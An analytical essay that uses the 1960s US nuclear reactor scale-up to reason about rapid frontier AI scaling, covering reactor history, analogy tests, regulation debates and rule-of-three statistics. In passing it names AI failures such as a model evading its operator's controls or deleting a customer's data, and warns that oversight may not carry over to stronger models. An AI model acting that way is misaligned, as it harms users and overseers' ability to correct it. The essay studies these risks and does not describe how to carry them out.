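# Nuclear reactor scale-up as an analogy for rapid AI capability scaling

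## How reactors outgrew the experience of running them

During the 1960s, American manufacturers increased the size of the nuclear power reactors they sold from about 200 to about 1,100 megawatts of electricity (MWe). This scale-up outpaced operating experience, which is what people learn from running a system in real service rather than from testing or analysing it. Utilities ordered dozens of large plants before anyone had run one, and engineers found many of the defects after the plants were built. The episode is a possible precedent for artificial intelligence (AI), because AI companies also build more capable systems before they have learned much from running the previous ones.

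### How a light water reactor works

A nuclear power station makes steam to drive a turbine, as a coal-fired station does, but its heat comes from fission. When a neutron strikes a uranium atom, the atom splits and releases energy and more neutrons, which split other atoms and sustain the chain reaction. In a light water reactor, ordinary water slows the neutrons, which makes them more likely to cause fission, and carries heat away from the core, where the fuel sits. The plant turns about a third of the heat into electricity, so a 1,000 MWe unit produces about 3,000 megawatts of heat (MWt).

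*Innovation Pathway Study*, a history by Gillespie, Johnson and colleagues (2016) for the US Department of Energy, describes the two kinds of water-cooled reactor that American utilities bought. In a pressurized water reactor, high pressure keeps the water in the core from boiling, and the hot water passes its heat to a second loop, where steam forms. In a boiling water reactor, the core boils the water directly. Westinghouse led the market for the first type, and General Electric sold the second. Both types depend on electric pumps to keep water moving through the core. If grid power fails, diesel generators at the plant can run a separate set of emergency pumps, according to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

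Operators can stop the chain reaction within seconds by pushing neutron-absorbing rods into the core, but the fuel keeps producing heat because the radioactive fragments left by fission continue to break down. This decay heat is about 6 percent of full power just after shutdown, about 1 percent an hour later and roughly half a percent after a day. In a 3,000 MWt reactor, the heat just after shutdown is about 180 megawatts, as much as a 60 MWe plant produces while running normally. If nothing carries it away, the water boils off and the fuel melts.

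In the thinking of the 1960s, such a melt would usually result from a loss-of-coolant accident, in which water escapes from the cooling circuit, for instance through a broken pipe, and the fuel overheats. Designers provided an emergency core cooling system, a set of pumps, tanks and pipes that puts water back into the core. They also built a containment building around the reactor to hold in radioactive material if the core is damaged anyway. According to the NRC, its concrete and steel walls are three to five feet thick in a boiling water plant.

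As reactors grew, engineers could rely less on that building. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010), the NRC's own history, recounts that experts trusted the containment of a small reactor to hold even if the core melted through the steel vessel around it. Larger cores produced more decay heat, and manufacturers did not enlarge the containment in proportion. In 1966 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the federal agency that then both promoted and regulated nuclear power, set up a task force on core melting under William Ergen of Oak Ridge National Laboratory. In October 1967 the group concluded that a meltdown was improbable, but that a loss-of-coolant accident could breach the containment if emergency cooling failed. From then on, public safety depended heavily on a cooling system that nobody had tested in a full-size reactor, and utilities were already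 in the middle of their first large wave of reactor orders.

### From 200 to 1,100 megawatts

The first American plant built for commercial service, at Shippingport in Pennsylvania, started up in 1957 with a capacity of 60 MWe. The next few had capacities of 160 to 200 MWe. *Nuclear Power*, a history of the industry in the magazine Invention & Technology, reports that they ran mostly without trouble, although several cost far more to build than planned. Utilities remained wary, and for some years almost nobody in the United States ordered a large plant without a subsidy.

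That changed in December 1963, when General Electric agreed to build the Oyster Creek plant in New Jersey for the Jersey Central Power and Light Company. The price was fixed at $66 million and the design output was 515 MWe, about two and a half times that of the largest reactors then running. (Some histories give a higher output. The utility expected to run the plant eventually at 620 MWe, as a contemporary account quoted in Atomic Insights' *GE BWR's Like Oyster Creek and Vermont Yankee Were Originally Designed* explains.)

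Over the following years, designs grew from 500 to 800 to 1,000 MWe, but Walker and Wellock point out that operating experience was still limited to units of around 200 MWe or less. Engineers worked out a larger unit from the design of a smaller one without first operating the sizes in between, a practice the industry called "design by extrapolation."

Reactor orders multiplied at the same time. The table compares the NRC historians' count with the one in *Cost Escalation in Nuclear Power* (Montgomery and Quirk, 1978), an economic study from the California Institute of Technology. The counts differ by a few units, but both show the surge.

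| Year | Reactors ordered, Walker and Wellock | Nuclear share of all generating capacity ordered, Walker and Wellock | Reactors ordered, Montgomery and Quirk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1965 | 4 | 17% | 7 |
| 1966 | 20 | 36% | 21 |
| 1967 | 31 | 49% | 31 |
| 1968 | 17 | 47% | 16 |

At the end of 1967, by Montgomery and Quirk's figures, the United States had only nine power reactors in commercial service, with a combined capacity of 1,004 MWe. Utilities already had single units of nearly 1,100 MWe on order. Between the Oyster Creek contract in 1963 and the plant's first operation in 1969, the AEC issued 38 construction permits for reactors larger than Oyster Creek, 28 of them for units of 800 to 1,100 MWe.

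*Nuclear Power's Growing Pains*, a Resources article from about January 1970, reported that 15 plants totaling 3,900 MWe were running or nearly so, and another 89, totaling almost 75,000 MWe, were under construction or announced. The average plant in the second group was more than three times the size of the average plant in the first. Oyster Creek had entered commercial service only in late December, two years late, and its operating experience, the article noted, "still lies ahead". James Jasper, cited in Invention & Technology, said that at no point from 1962 to 1972 did the country have a plant in operation as large as the smallest then on order.

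Many of the buyers were also new to the business. Gillespie and colleagues found that about 45 utilities had ordered or built a nuclear plant before Oyster Creek came on line, and that half of all the utilities that adopted nuclear power ended up with a single reactor. Only about one in ten acted as its own designer or construction manager. The existing experience was therefore scattered among manufacturers, engineering firms and owners, many of which had little or none.

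The regulators fell behind too. The AEC licensed a plant in two steps, granting a construction permit if the application gave "reasonable assurance" that the plant could run safely, then reviewing the finished plant before allowing the owner to load fuel. This gave the agency time to settle open safety questions during construction, but it also meant that utilities were building before those questions were settled. Between 1965 and 1970 the regulatory staff grew by about 50 percent and its caseload by about 600 percent, or nearly five times as much work for each person. The average wait for a construction permit rose from about a year to more than 18 months. Applications also became harder to review, because extrapolated designs raised problems that reviewers had not met before. In 1969, according to Invention & Technology, the AEC had three people evaluating emergency cooling designs for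 all the new reactors.

Utilities blamed the agency for the delay, and one executive likened licensing to the Spanish Inquisition. Montgomery and Quirk attribute a major part of the delay to the bottleneck among reviewers, and only a small part to the citizens' groups that had begun to contest applications. According to their evidence, the staff and expert review of an uncontested plant was part of a ten-month process in 1966, but by 1970 the review alone took a year and a half or more.

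### Why vendors and utilities did not wait

The Oyster Creek deal was a "turnkey" contract, under which the manufacturer delivered a finished plant at a fixed price and bore any overrun. The price was $132 per kilowatt of capacity, compared with about $180 for two large plants that the government had just subsidised and $110 to $160 for a coal plant. General Electric expected to lose money on the deal and hoped to create a market. Westinghouse followed with similar offers, and the companies sold 13 or 14 plants this way before they withdrew the terms in 1966. Counts vary because one contract had a capped price. Montgomery and Quirk put the two companies' combined losses at roughly $1 billion, which they call an educated guess.

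Utilities kept ordering reactors after manufacturers stopped offering fixed turnkey prices. The common explanation is that those prices misled utilities into expecting later plants to cost about the same, when they actually cost two to three times as much. Montgomery and Quirk doubt that this is the whole story. Most of the overruns came from wage rises, licensing costs and falling productivity after 1966, which the manufacturers were no better placed to foresee than their customers. They prefer to see the turnkey plants as demonstration projects that the manufacturers paid for. Progress on the building sites eased utilities' doubts about whether large reactors were technically feasible, and the manufacturers then handed the risk of overruns back to the buyers. Under either explanation, the reassurance came from construction, which showed that firms could build a large reactor but showed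 very little about how one would run.

The case for size itself was economic. Spinrad (1980), in *Scaling and Learning in Nuclear Energy*, sets out the rule that engineers learned. The cost of a plant depends roughly on how much material goes into it, which grows with the surface area of its buildings and equipment, while its output grows with their volume. Surface grows as the two-thirds power of volume. If *P* is output, then

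total cost ∝ *P*^(2/3), and cost per unit of output ∝ *P*^(−1/3).

Going from 200 to 1,000 MWe multiplies output by five, so under this rule the cost per kilowatt falls by about 40 percent. Spinrad argues that the rule must fail beyond some size because large projects are harder to manage and take longer to build, systems with more components break down more often, and big parts take longer to repair. A later analysis by the US Energy Information Administration, reported by Gillespie and colleagues, found that larger American reactors would have cost less per kilowatt if they had taken no longer to build than smaller ones. But they did take longer, and the extra time more than cancelled the saving.

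Precedent also seemed to favour the jump. Makers of coal-fired plants had designed by extrapolation since the early 1950s, and until the mid-1960s it appeared to work, so the nuclear vendors adopted the practice. By the end of the decade it was disappointing the owners of coal plants as well. One utility executive had hoped that the huge new coal units would run like the familiar ones, but complained that they "sure as hell don't". Coal was also an imperfect precedent from the start, because a coal plant that works badly costs its owner money but has no radioactive material to release. Engineers could therefore change its design freely and see what happened.

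Other pressures had the same effect. Demand for electricity was doubling every ten years or less. Utilities had begun to pool their power, which let a company build a larger station than its own customers needed and sell the surplus. Campaigns against air pollution were beginning to target coal. Federal policy openly favoured nuclear power. The AEC had paid for much of the research, and the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limited what an owner would have to pay after an accident. General Electric and Westinghouse had told Congress they would not sell commercial reactors without that protection.

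Spinrad observes a tension in young technologies between building large to compete sooner and building small to learn cheaply. American firms clearly chose to build large. Canada, which used a different reactor type, kept to smaller units and came to build them in sets. It started up a single 206 MWe plant in 1968, four 515 MWe units in the early 1970s and four 740 MWe units in the late 1970s. Lovering (2025), in *Right-Sizing Reactors*, compares the American record with those of France, South Korea and China, which also built large reactors but standardised their designs, paced their construction and contained their costs much better. The comparison concerns cost more than safety, and those countries had centralised, state-supported industries that the United States lacked. Still, it suggests that the speed and variety with which American firms introduced large reactors were more of a problem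 than the size itself.

The first 1,000 MWe units entered service in 1973 and 1974, when the industry was already in difficulty. Small-scale tests had cast doubt on emergency cooling and led to long public hearings. Regulators were ordering changes to plants under construction, and construction time rose from 5.5 years in 1967 to 8.5 in 1974. Growth in electricity demand fell sharply after the 1973 oil embargo, and cancellations soon outnumbered new orders. In 1975 the newly created NRC took over the AEC's regulatory work. That year, a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama nearly disabled a reactor's safety equipment. In March 1979 part of the core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Gillespie and colleagues could not separate the effects of size, regulation and inexperience on delays and rising costs, and slower growth in demand would have hurt the industry whatever size of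 reactor it had chosen.

### Scaling in AI

The AI systems discussed here are models, which are large networks of adjustable numbers called parameters. A computer tunes these parameters by processing enormous amounts of text and other data. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. Scaling means making models more capable by increasing what goes into them, mainly the number of parameters, the amount of data and the computing power used in training. Developers have found that a model's error in predicting text falls fairly regularly as computing power rises, approximately as *L* = *E* + *aC*^(−*b*), where *L* is the error, *C* is the computing power, *E* is a floor below which the error does not fall, and *a* and *b* are constants estimated from smaller models. Like the engineers' rule for cost, this power law describes a single quantity. Developers can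 use it to estimate a large model's error before paying to train the model, but it does not predict what the model will be able to do or how it will behave with users.

A large reactor took years to build. Training a frontier model typically takes weeks or months once the data centre exists, and developers need not start from scratch for each release. They can train an existing model further, for instance on programming tasks or examples of good answers, and release the result as a new version. They can also begin work on a successor while the current model is in service. To deliver a new model, they load new files onto servers, and millions of people may be using it the same day. With several companies competing for the same customers, successive frontier models now arrive months apart, and sometimes only weeks.

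Developers also use releases to make models safer. Alignment is the work of getting an AI system to act as its developers and users intend, and iterative alignment is the practice of deploying a system, finding what goes wrong and correcting it in the next version. Before release, a company tests the model and trains it to refuse certain requests. After release, staff study complaints, attempts at misuse and logs of unexpected behaviour, then change the training or add safeguards. Some failures are discovered only then, because users try things that testers did not think of. Developers can learn from these failures only as fast as they occur and somebody notices them, and a new model may be in training before they have all been found.

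## The argument from reactors to AI, premise by premise

Few writers on AI argue from the reactor scale-up itself. Those who look to nuclear history mostly draw on weapons, treaties and regulators. The following argument is a reconstruction, laid out so that a reader can accept or reject each step separately:

1. Manufacturers enlarged reactors before anyone had run smaller ones for long.
2. As a result, the larger plants contained defects that more experience would have revealed.
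3. The defects surfaced in service, at high cost.
4. AI companies are scaling up capability in the same order, building each new model before they have learned much from running the last.
5. AI shares the features that turned early enlargement into costly defects.

The conclusion is that people should expect defects in AI systems to appear while the systems are in use, and should ask whether those defects will be visible (someone notices them before they do serious harm), survivable (people can recover from the harm) and correctable (someone can repair them at a bearable price).

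### The nuclear premises

Premise 1 is hardly in dispute. Koomey, writing with Nathan Hultman in *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause*, counts the rush to build ahead of experience among the industry's structural problems. Koomey adds that construction of many reactors began with as little as 10 percent of the design complete.

Premise 2 is harder to establish because it concerns experience that nobody gained. Running a plant for a few years exposes common faults, such as sticking valves or cracked pipes, but seldom a chain of failures that occurs once in thousands of reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year). Some faults would have appeared in a plant of any size. The premise holds best for faults that came with the larger designs and showed up within a few years of operation.

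Later records do show that reactors ran much better once their operators had long experience. Benson (2022), in *Splitting the Uranium Triangle*, collected the event reports that owners must send to the NRC when, for instance, safety equipment fails or a reactor shuts down unexpectedly. The typical reactor filed about 97 percent fewer reports in 2020 than in 1984. Reactors that entered service later did no better than older ones, so the improvement came from within existing plants, not from newer designs. Benson also found that a reactor's reports tracked those of near-identical reactors more closely than those of its wider design family, which suggests that much of what operators learn applies only to very similar plants. American utilities had spread their orders over many designs and owners, which slowed that kind of learning.

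Benson's evidence that size itself caused trouble is much weaker. Doubling a reactor's heat output was associated with about 9 percent more reports, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out no effect. The data also begin in 1984, after operators had dealt with many early faults.

The cost in premise 3 was mainly financial, and even that took years to establish. In 1978 Montgomery and Quirk reported a claim that units of 1,000 MWe or more were running poorly and needed expensive maintenance, but they considered the question unsettled because the typical large unit had operated for only two or three years. Utilities had ordered the first such units about a decade earlier. By mid-1976 another 134 reactors were being licensed or built, and they were perhaps 50% larger on average than those already running.

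### What makes an analogy work

Any two technologies have something in common, so premise 5 needs a way to tell which common features matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the general form of an argument by analogy. A source (here reactors) resembles a target (AI) in certain known respects and has some further feature, so the target plausibly has that feature or one like it. John Maynard Keynes called the known similarities the positive analogy and the known differences the negative analogy. The neutral analogy consists of features of the source for which nobody yet knows whether the target has a counterpart.

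Counting similarities is a poor way to judge the strength of an argument from analogy. Swans of the same colour and lines of the same length share a logical structure: if *a* matches *b* and *b* matches *c*, then *a* matches *c*. Swans of one colour often gather in groups, but it would be absurd to expect lines of equal length to do so. The philosopher Mary Hesse therefore required that the shared features be causally connected, in the source, to the feature the argument carries over, and that no essential part of that causal account be missing from the target. Physicists once reasoned about heat by comparing it to a flowing fluid, for example, and on Hesse's view the comparison became unacceptable when they learned that heat, unlike a fluid, is not conserved.

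Paul Bartha later stated the test as two conditions. First, an advocate must spell out how the shared features are connected to the predicted one in the source case, which shows which of them explain it. Second, there must be reason to think that the same connection could hold in the target case, with no critical difference to prevent it. For reactors and AI, this means asking what caused the costly defects of the 1960s and 1970s and looking for those causes in AI.

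| Feature of the reactor scale-up | What it helps to explain | AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers could estimate a larger unit's cost but not everything about how it would run | Why defects got past the designers | Shared: developers can estimate a larger model's error in predicting text, but not how it will behave with users |
| Firms committed themselves to larger units before running the previous ones for long | Why one fault could reach many plants | Shared, over months instead of years |
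| Years passed between an order and the first day of operation | Why utilities had dozens of large plants on order before one had run | Different: millions of people may use a new model on its first day |
| Steel and concrete fixed the design in place | Why correction was so expensive | Different for a model on its developer's servers, which staff can change or withdraw |
| A safeguard that was adequate for small units, the containment building, became less reliable for large ones | Why the worst possible accident became more serious | Unknown in extent: oversight that is adequate for weaker models may fail for stronger ones |

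AI shares most of the features that explain why defects got into operating reactors, but few of those that explain why the defects were so expensive. The one important exception is open-weight models. Their developers publish the trained parameters, so anyone can copy, run and alter the models, and the developers cannot recall the copies. Premise 5 is therefore about half true, and it supports the argument's conclusion better than it would support a prediction that AI will repeat the reactor industry's losses.

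AI companies already find faults after release, so the first half of that conclusion hardly depends on the reactor analogy. The analogy is more useful for judging how much a good safety record should reassure us. The small early plants ran mostly without trouble, but that was weak evidence about the large ones, because engineers could rely less on the containment in large plants. If the safeguards on today's AI models work partly because the models are limited, a clean record with those models will be similarly weak evidence about their successors.

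The philosopher John Norton objects to formal tests of this kind. Norton thinks no general rule makes analogies reliable, and that each one depends on particular facts about the two things compared, which have to be established. On this view, the table above only lists what to investigate. That is enough for an argument meant only to show that a conclusion is worth investigating. The encyclopedia distinguishes such arguments from those that raise a conclusion's probability, and the reactor argument is much stronger as the first kind.

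### Weapons and power plants as precedents

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw explicit lessons for governing AI from nuclear history, theory or institutions. Hatz searched academic databases and the web, and left out works that only mentioned the analogy or made no recommendations. The 43 works fall into four problem areas.

One group of writings studies the early years of a transformative technology. It includes Katja Grace's account of Leo Szilard, the physicist who tried to keep fission research secret before the bomb existed, and several studies of the Baruch Plan, the failed 1946 proposal for international control of atomic energy. Another group covers security and strategy. For example, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues adapt nuclear deterrence into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction," in which rival states don't attempt to dominate AI because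 each could sabotage the other's attempt.

A large group of writers focuses on international institutions and agreements. Many of them discuss the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities, as a model for an AI agency, though most also stress that software is much harder to monitor than uranium. Some would instead control advanced computer chips, as governments control the material for bombs.

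The last area, domestic safety regulation, is the newest and the closest to the reactor scale-up. Researchers in this area study how regulators such as the NRC and the Federal Aviation Administration operate. They propose that AI developers should have to show that risks stay below set limits, that companies should report accidents and near misses, and that nuclear liability law could guide compensation for AI disasters. But going by Hatz's summaries, none of the 43 works is a case study of the enlargement of reactors in the 1960s. The literature is mostly about the institutions that people built to control nuclear technology, and much less about how the technology itself grew.

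Critics often reply that AI and nuclear technology are too different for such lessons. Hatz answers that even without close similarity, a comparison can supply concepts, warn of policies that failed, or make ambitious proposals easier to discuss. This is a fair defence of using history to generate ideas, but predictions about AI still have to meet the same test. Any version of the comparison also has two limits, which Hatz reports from earlier authors: there is only one nuclear history, and nobody can rerun it to see what would have happened otherwise.

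Arguments from weapons and arguments from power plants also need separate treatment. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, list ten similarities between AI and nuclear weapons and ten differences, and judge the differences more important. For example, AI is general-purpose, often openly available and led by private companies, and it has not yet caused mass deaths. They also argue that a sharp line separates civil from military nuclear programmes, whereas the same AI system can help a chemist design a medicine or a poison. The historian Elisabeth Röhrlich disputes that the line is sharp. She argues in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory for the regulation* that most crises over the spread of nuclear weapons centred on disagreements about where it lay.

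Several of these objections are weaker when the precedent is a power plant rather than a weapon. Private companies competed to sell American reactors to private utilities, and in the 1960s the plants had not caused mass deaths either. Unlike a weapon, which does harm when it works as intended, a reactor does harm when something goes wrong, and its owner is among those who lose. The reactor precedent therefore suits AI failures that the developer did not want, such as a model that deletes a customer's data or evades its operator's controls. It helps little with deliberate misuse, or with governments that seek AI for military advantage. AI also still differs from reactors in its breadth and in how it can be copied, since a reactor makes electricity at one site, while a model does many kinds of work wherever people run it.

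### The case that caution did the damage

Some people read the same history differently and blame caution and shifting rules rather than haste. No member of the American public is known to have died from radiation released by a commercial power reactor. Even at Three Mile Island, the country's worst reactor accident, the containment held and little radiation escaped. Coal plants kill people through air pollution even when working normally. Yet during the 1970s regulators kept adding and changing requirements during construction, until hardly any utility could afford to order a reactor.

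On this reading, this happened because the public blames regulators for accidents but not for the illnesses caused by coal plants that run in place of unbuilt reactors. Each new rule is therefore easy to defend, and officials rarely have a reason to withdraw an old one. If AI followed the same course, society could lose medical discoveries, cheaper services and safer machines, and the people harmed would never know what they had lost.

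People with different views of AI accept some version of this account. The investor Marc Andreessen believes the precautionary principle, which puts the burden on developers to show that a technology is safe, was invented to stop civilian nuclear power. In his October 2023 manifesto, he warns that focusing on regulation and harm could deprive the world of breakthroughs on the scale of electricity and vaccines, according to Axios' *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says* (2023). An opinion article in The Hill opposes modelling AI policy on the AEC, arguing that this would repeat mistakes that stifled innovation. Slow Boring's *the techno optimists fallacy* criticises sweeping optimism about technology, but agrees that activists in the 1970s succeeded in making the regulatory burden on nuclear power uneconomic.

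Some writers draw on the same history when discussing an AI pause. Barnett (2023), in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, warns that a temporary halt could become permanent. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany announced a three-month nuclear moratorium, which became part of a complete phase-out. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* accepts that a "regulatory ratchet", in which requirements tighten and seldom loosen, made new American reactors uneconomic, and that AI could go the same way. But it treats that prospect as tolerable, because the wider economy kept growing and innovating without the reactors.

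The economist John Quiggin (2023) gives a related answer to Andreessen, pointing to solar power, which by then was adding about 400 gigawatts a year, almost as much as the entire installed capacity of nuclear power. Its growth shows that the losses from a stalled technology can be smaller than they first appear. It also fits the argument from experience rather well, since solar panel makers produce millions of small, similar units and can improve them quickly.

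### What the evidence supports

Utilities were already cancelling reactors and ordering few new ones before Three Mile Island, so the simplest version of the rival reading, in which the accident and the reaction to it ended American nuclear construction, is wrong about the timing. Hultman and Koomey (2013) found that 40 percent of all American reactor cancellations between 1960 and 2010 came before the accident. The Wilson Quarterly's *atomic energy 1945 1985* counted 40 cancelled orders in the four years before it and 61 in the years that followed. New orders fell from 41 in 1973 to two in 1978, according to Time's *It’s dim now, but the future of nuclear power may brighten*, and utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973.

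These figures show that the accident was at most a minor cause of the cancellations, but they do not rule out regulation, which had tightened well before 1979. The electricity market was changing too. Koomey shows that growth in demand fell from about 7 percent a year between 1960 and the early 1970s to about 3 percent from the late 1970s. Utilities normally aim for 15 to 20 percent more capacity than peak demand requires. They had 27 percent more in 1974, 35 percent in 1975, and between 30 and 41 percent from then until 1984. Interest rates reached about 20 percent around 1980, which was ruinous for companies that had borrowed heavily to build plants that were not yet earning anything. Even under the rules of 1966, many utilities would have had good reason to cancel reactors.

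The cost evidence gives more support to the rival reading. Montgomery and Quirk report that new reactors cost about $150 per kilowatt in the late 1960s and $560 in 1976, an increase far faster than general inflation. They warn that the early figures are almost useless for comparison, because manufacturers had absorbed losses on the turnkey plants. But the average still rose from $217 in 1972, after most of those plants were finished, to $560 in 1976. They attribute the increases before 1970 mainly to bottlenecks in construction, equipment supply and licensing. They attribute those after 1970 mostly to environmental and antitrust reviews and stricter safety standards, which intervenors, the outside parties who contested licences, had brought about. They reached this division by working through the history, and they doubted that statistical models could do better with so few and such varied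 plants.

The most abrupt of these changes came in July 1971, when a federal appeals court ruled on the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland. The court required the AEC to prepare its own environmental impact statements, covering more than radiation. Licensing largely stopped for 18 months. Benson calculates that construction permits issued before the ruling had taken 14 months on average, while applications pending at the time took 40. *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation* (Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues, 2026) puts the average at 13 months in 1966 and 37 in 1970, and the later figure probably includes many of the applications that the ruling held up. This delay was unrelated to defects in large reactors, so the argument from haste cannot explain it.

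### Did longer review make reactors safer?

If the added scrutiny achieved nothing, the rival reading would be very strong. To test this, Benson examined whether reactors that had waited longer for an operating licence, which an owner needed before starting up, later reported fewer events. The data were event reports from 115 reactors between 1984 and 2020, about 45,000 monthly observations. Benson compared reactors at the same point in time and allowed for their age, size and ownership, their builders' experience, and the politics of their state.

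A wait 1 percent longer went with about 0.4 percent fewer reported events per month. If *T* is the length of the review, the relationship is approximately

expected events ∝ *T*^(−0.4).

Operating licence reviews averaged 21 months before the Calvert Cliffs ruling and 82 months for applications filed after it, 3.9 times as long. Benson estimates that a 1 percent longer review is associated with about 0.4 percent fewer reported events, so an increase of that size is associated with 42 percent fewer (3.9^(−0.4) ≈ 0.58). With other sets of controls, the estimated reduction per 1 percent ranged from 0.27 to 0.51 percent.

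Benson does not claim that the longer reviews caused the improvement. Utilities sometimes slowed their own projects when money was short or demand was weak, so the length of a review is an imperfect measure of how closely the regulator examined a plant. The reports also record mostly minor events, and a plant with fewer of them does not necessarily have a proportionately lower chance of a meltdown. The study also does not compare the benefit with the cost of keeping a finished or nearly finished plant idle.

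Only some kinds of delay were associated with better operation. Longer construction-permit reviews made no measurable difference, perhaps because designs were still so incomplete, or because the lessons from each review spread to every plant, leaving no difference between plants to measure. State government opposition was also associated with longer waits for an operating licence, but its extent had no measurable relation to later events. Benson's results therefore count against the claim that scrutiny was useless, but they are consistent with the complaint that much of the delay served no purpose.

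### How haste led to late rules

The two readings overlap because early haste led to some of the later regulation. Utilities started building from unfinished designs, and the regulator's staff found gaps when the details arrived. Each gap could require an amendment to the plant's final safety report. Benson found that an increase of one standard deviation in the number of amendments, a typical amount of variation between plants, was associated with a 29 percent longer review for an operating licence. Plants that shared a standard design tended to need fewer amendments, but there were too few of these plants to be sure of the pattern.

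An earlier study by Linda Cohen, which Benson summarises, examined objections raised at hearings on construction permits. Hearings that dealt with preventing or containing accidents took about 11 months longer than others, while procedural objections made no clear difference to their length. Cohen concluded in 1979 that the delays came mainly from the regulators' own uncertainty about reactor safety. The dispute over emergency cooling is the clearest example. After the hearings of 1972 and 1973, the AEC adopted stricter criteria and applied them to plants that already had licences.

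Haste was not the only cause of the regulatory burden. A new law and a court required the environmental reviews, and some of the later burden came from the way inspectors behaved. Longstreth and colleagues describe a 1994 study, commissioned by nuclear utilities, which found that inspectors often demanded more than the rules required. In that study, 41 percent of the plant employees surveyed reported retribution for not going along with NRC requests. The fear of regulation also predated the large plants. In 1955, before the first commercial plant had opened, an AEC commissioner worried that nuclear power would be "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation".

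Advocates of the two readings disagree most sharply about whether strict, settled requirements in 1965 would have cost the industry less than the shifting ones it met in the 1970s. Such requirements might have spared utilities years of redesign, but they might also have locked in mistaken ideas about which accidents mattered or discouraged the first buyers. The American record doesn't show which would have happened, because nobody tried the alternative.

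An early 2025 article in Just Security warned that a single AI disaster could turn the public against the technology and bring heavy restrictions, as reactor accidents had done, and recommended light but expert oversight to prevent one. It cites an analysis associating Three Mile Island with a 72 percent fall in reactor construction worldwide, but American orders had already fallen far before the accident, so the accident may not explain all of that fall. The evidence of a public backlash is stronger. According to The Wilson Quarterly, a poll just before the accident found 53 percent in favour of more nuclear plants and 29 percent against, and afterwards opponents became a majority for the first time.

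The difference between reactors and AI that weakens the argument from haste also weakens the rival reading. New rules were so expensive for reactors because they stopped work on half-built plants while utilities kept paying interest, much as defects were expensive because workers had to alter finished structures. An AI developer can often change a model's training or safeguards within weeks. A delay could still hurt the company, since rivals might overtake it and expensive data centres might stand idle, but a new rule would seldom force it to tear out what it had built. But a long moratorium of the kind Barnett describes would hold back AI however cheaply developers could comply with ordinary rules.

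## What counts as operating experience

Whether American firms enlarged reactors too fast depends partly on how much they could have learned by waiting. By the late 1960s the industry had run hundreds of safety experiments and operated reactors for several years, mostly without trouble, but engineers could learn little from either about the plants then on order. AI companies also have many test results and a lot of experience with their models in use, and they have to judge how much of it applies to the next model.

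### Tests, time and use

Operating experience differs from testing because testers choose the conditions, and some conditions, such as the melting of a full-sized reactor core, are too large or too dangerous to create on purpose. The AEC had sponsored small-scale experiments since the early 1950s. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–1999* (Walker, 2000) recounts that they gave the agency little guidance on what worried it most by the late 1960s, a core melting after a loss of coolant.

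Testers also overlook some kinds of failure. In 1979, the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that the NRC had concentrated on large pipe breaks and paid too little attention to small leaks like the one that led to the accident.

Operating experience depends on how long plants have run as well as how many there are. One hundred reactors running for one year and one reactor running for 100 years both count as 100 reactor-years, but people learn different things from them. Radiation slowly changes the properties of steel, for example, and in the 1950s the AEC had little evidence about how. Running a hundred new plants for a year would reveal almost nothing about that, though it would expose a badly made valve much sooner than running a single plant would. AI may have slow effects too. A hundred million one-minute conversations do not show how a model behaves when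 it manages a project for three months, or whether people who rely on it gradually lose the ability to check its work.

Even real service helps operators at other plants only if somebody notices what happened and tells them. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators, apparently misled by a rising water level, interfered with the emergency pumps. The plant was running at only 9 percent of full power and came to no serious harm. The manufacturer and the NRC both investigated, but neither told other utilities how operators should respond to such a failure. Eighteen months later the operators at Three Mile Island, which had a reactor from the same manufacturer, made much the same mistake. Davis-Besse's time in service counted toward the national total of reactor-years even though those operators had learned nothing from it.

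### The rule of three

Statisticians have a simple way to work out how much a clean record proves. Suppose a system has gone through *n* trials without failing. A trial might be a year of a reactor's operation, or one prompt, the request that a user gives to an AI model. If every trial has the same chance *p* of failure, and one trial does not affect another, the chance of getting through all of them is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean record, set that chance at 5 percent:

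(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

A system with a failure rate above 3/*n* would have less than a 5 percent chance of producing the clean record, so one can be 95 percent confident that the true rate is lower. It may be far below this ceiling, or even zero, but one cannot establish that from the record alone.

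To show with 95% confidence that a reactor's chance of a serious accident is below 1 in 10,000 per year, a regulator needs about 30,000 reactor-years without one. This follows from the rule of three, which puts the upper bound on the yearly chance at 3/*n* after *n* accident-free reactor-years. A fleet of 100 reactors would take 300 years to accumulate that much experience. One accident during that time would raise the requirement to about 47,000 reactor-years.

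By March 1979, according to the President's Commission, American plants had accumulated "more than 400 reactor years", and no light water plant had melted its core. Taking the total as 400, the ceiling on the core-melt rate just before the accident was 3/400, or about 1 in 130 per reactor-year. At that rate, which the record could not rule out, a fleet of 100 reactors would have a core melt every 16 months. Even with the accident included, the rate remained uncertain. One accident in 400 reactor-years gives a best estimate of 1 in 400, with a 95 percent confidence interval from roughly 1 in 16,000 to 1 in 70. The commission concluded that people should have expected such an accident within that many reactor-years, based on a 1974 study that estimated risk from component failure rates.

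AI models can be tried far more often than reactors, but they also need far more trials. If a model answers a million test prompts without a failure, its failure rate could still be as high as three per million. At a billion prompts a day, that would allow 3,000 failures a day. That may be tolerable if the failures are rude answers, but not if they are workable instructions for a nerve agent. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) puts the typical evaluation set at only hundreds to thousands of queries, while models in service receive billions a day. With a thousand failure-free tests, a model receiving a billion prompts a day could still fail three million times a day.

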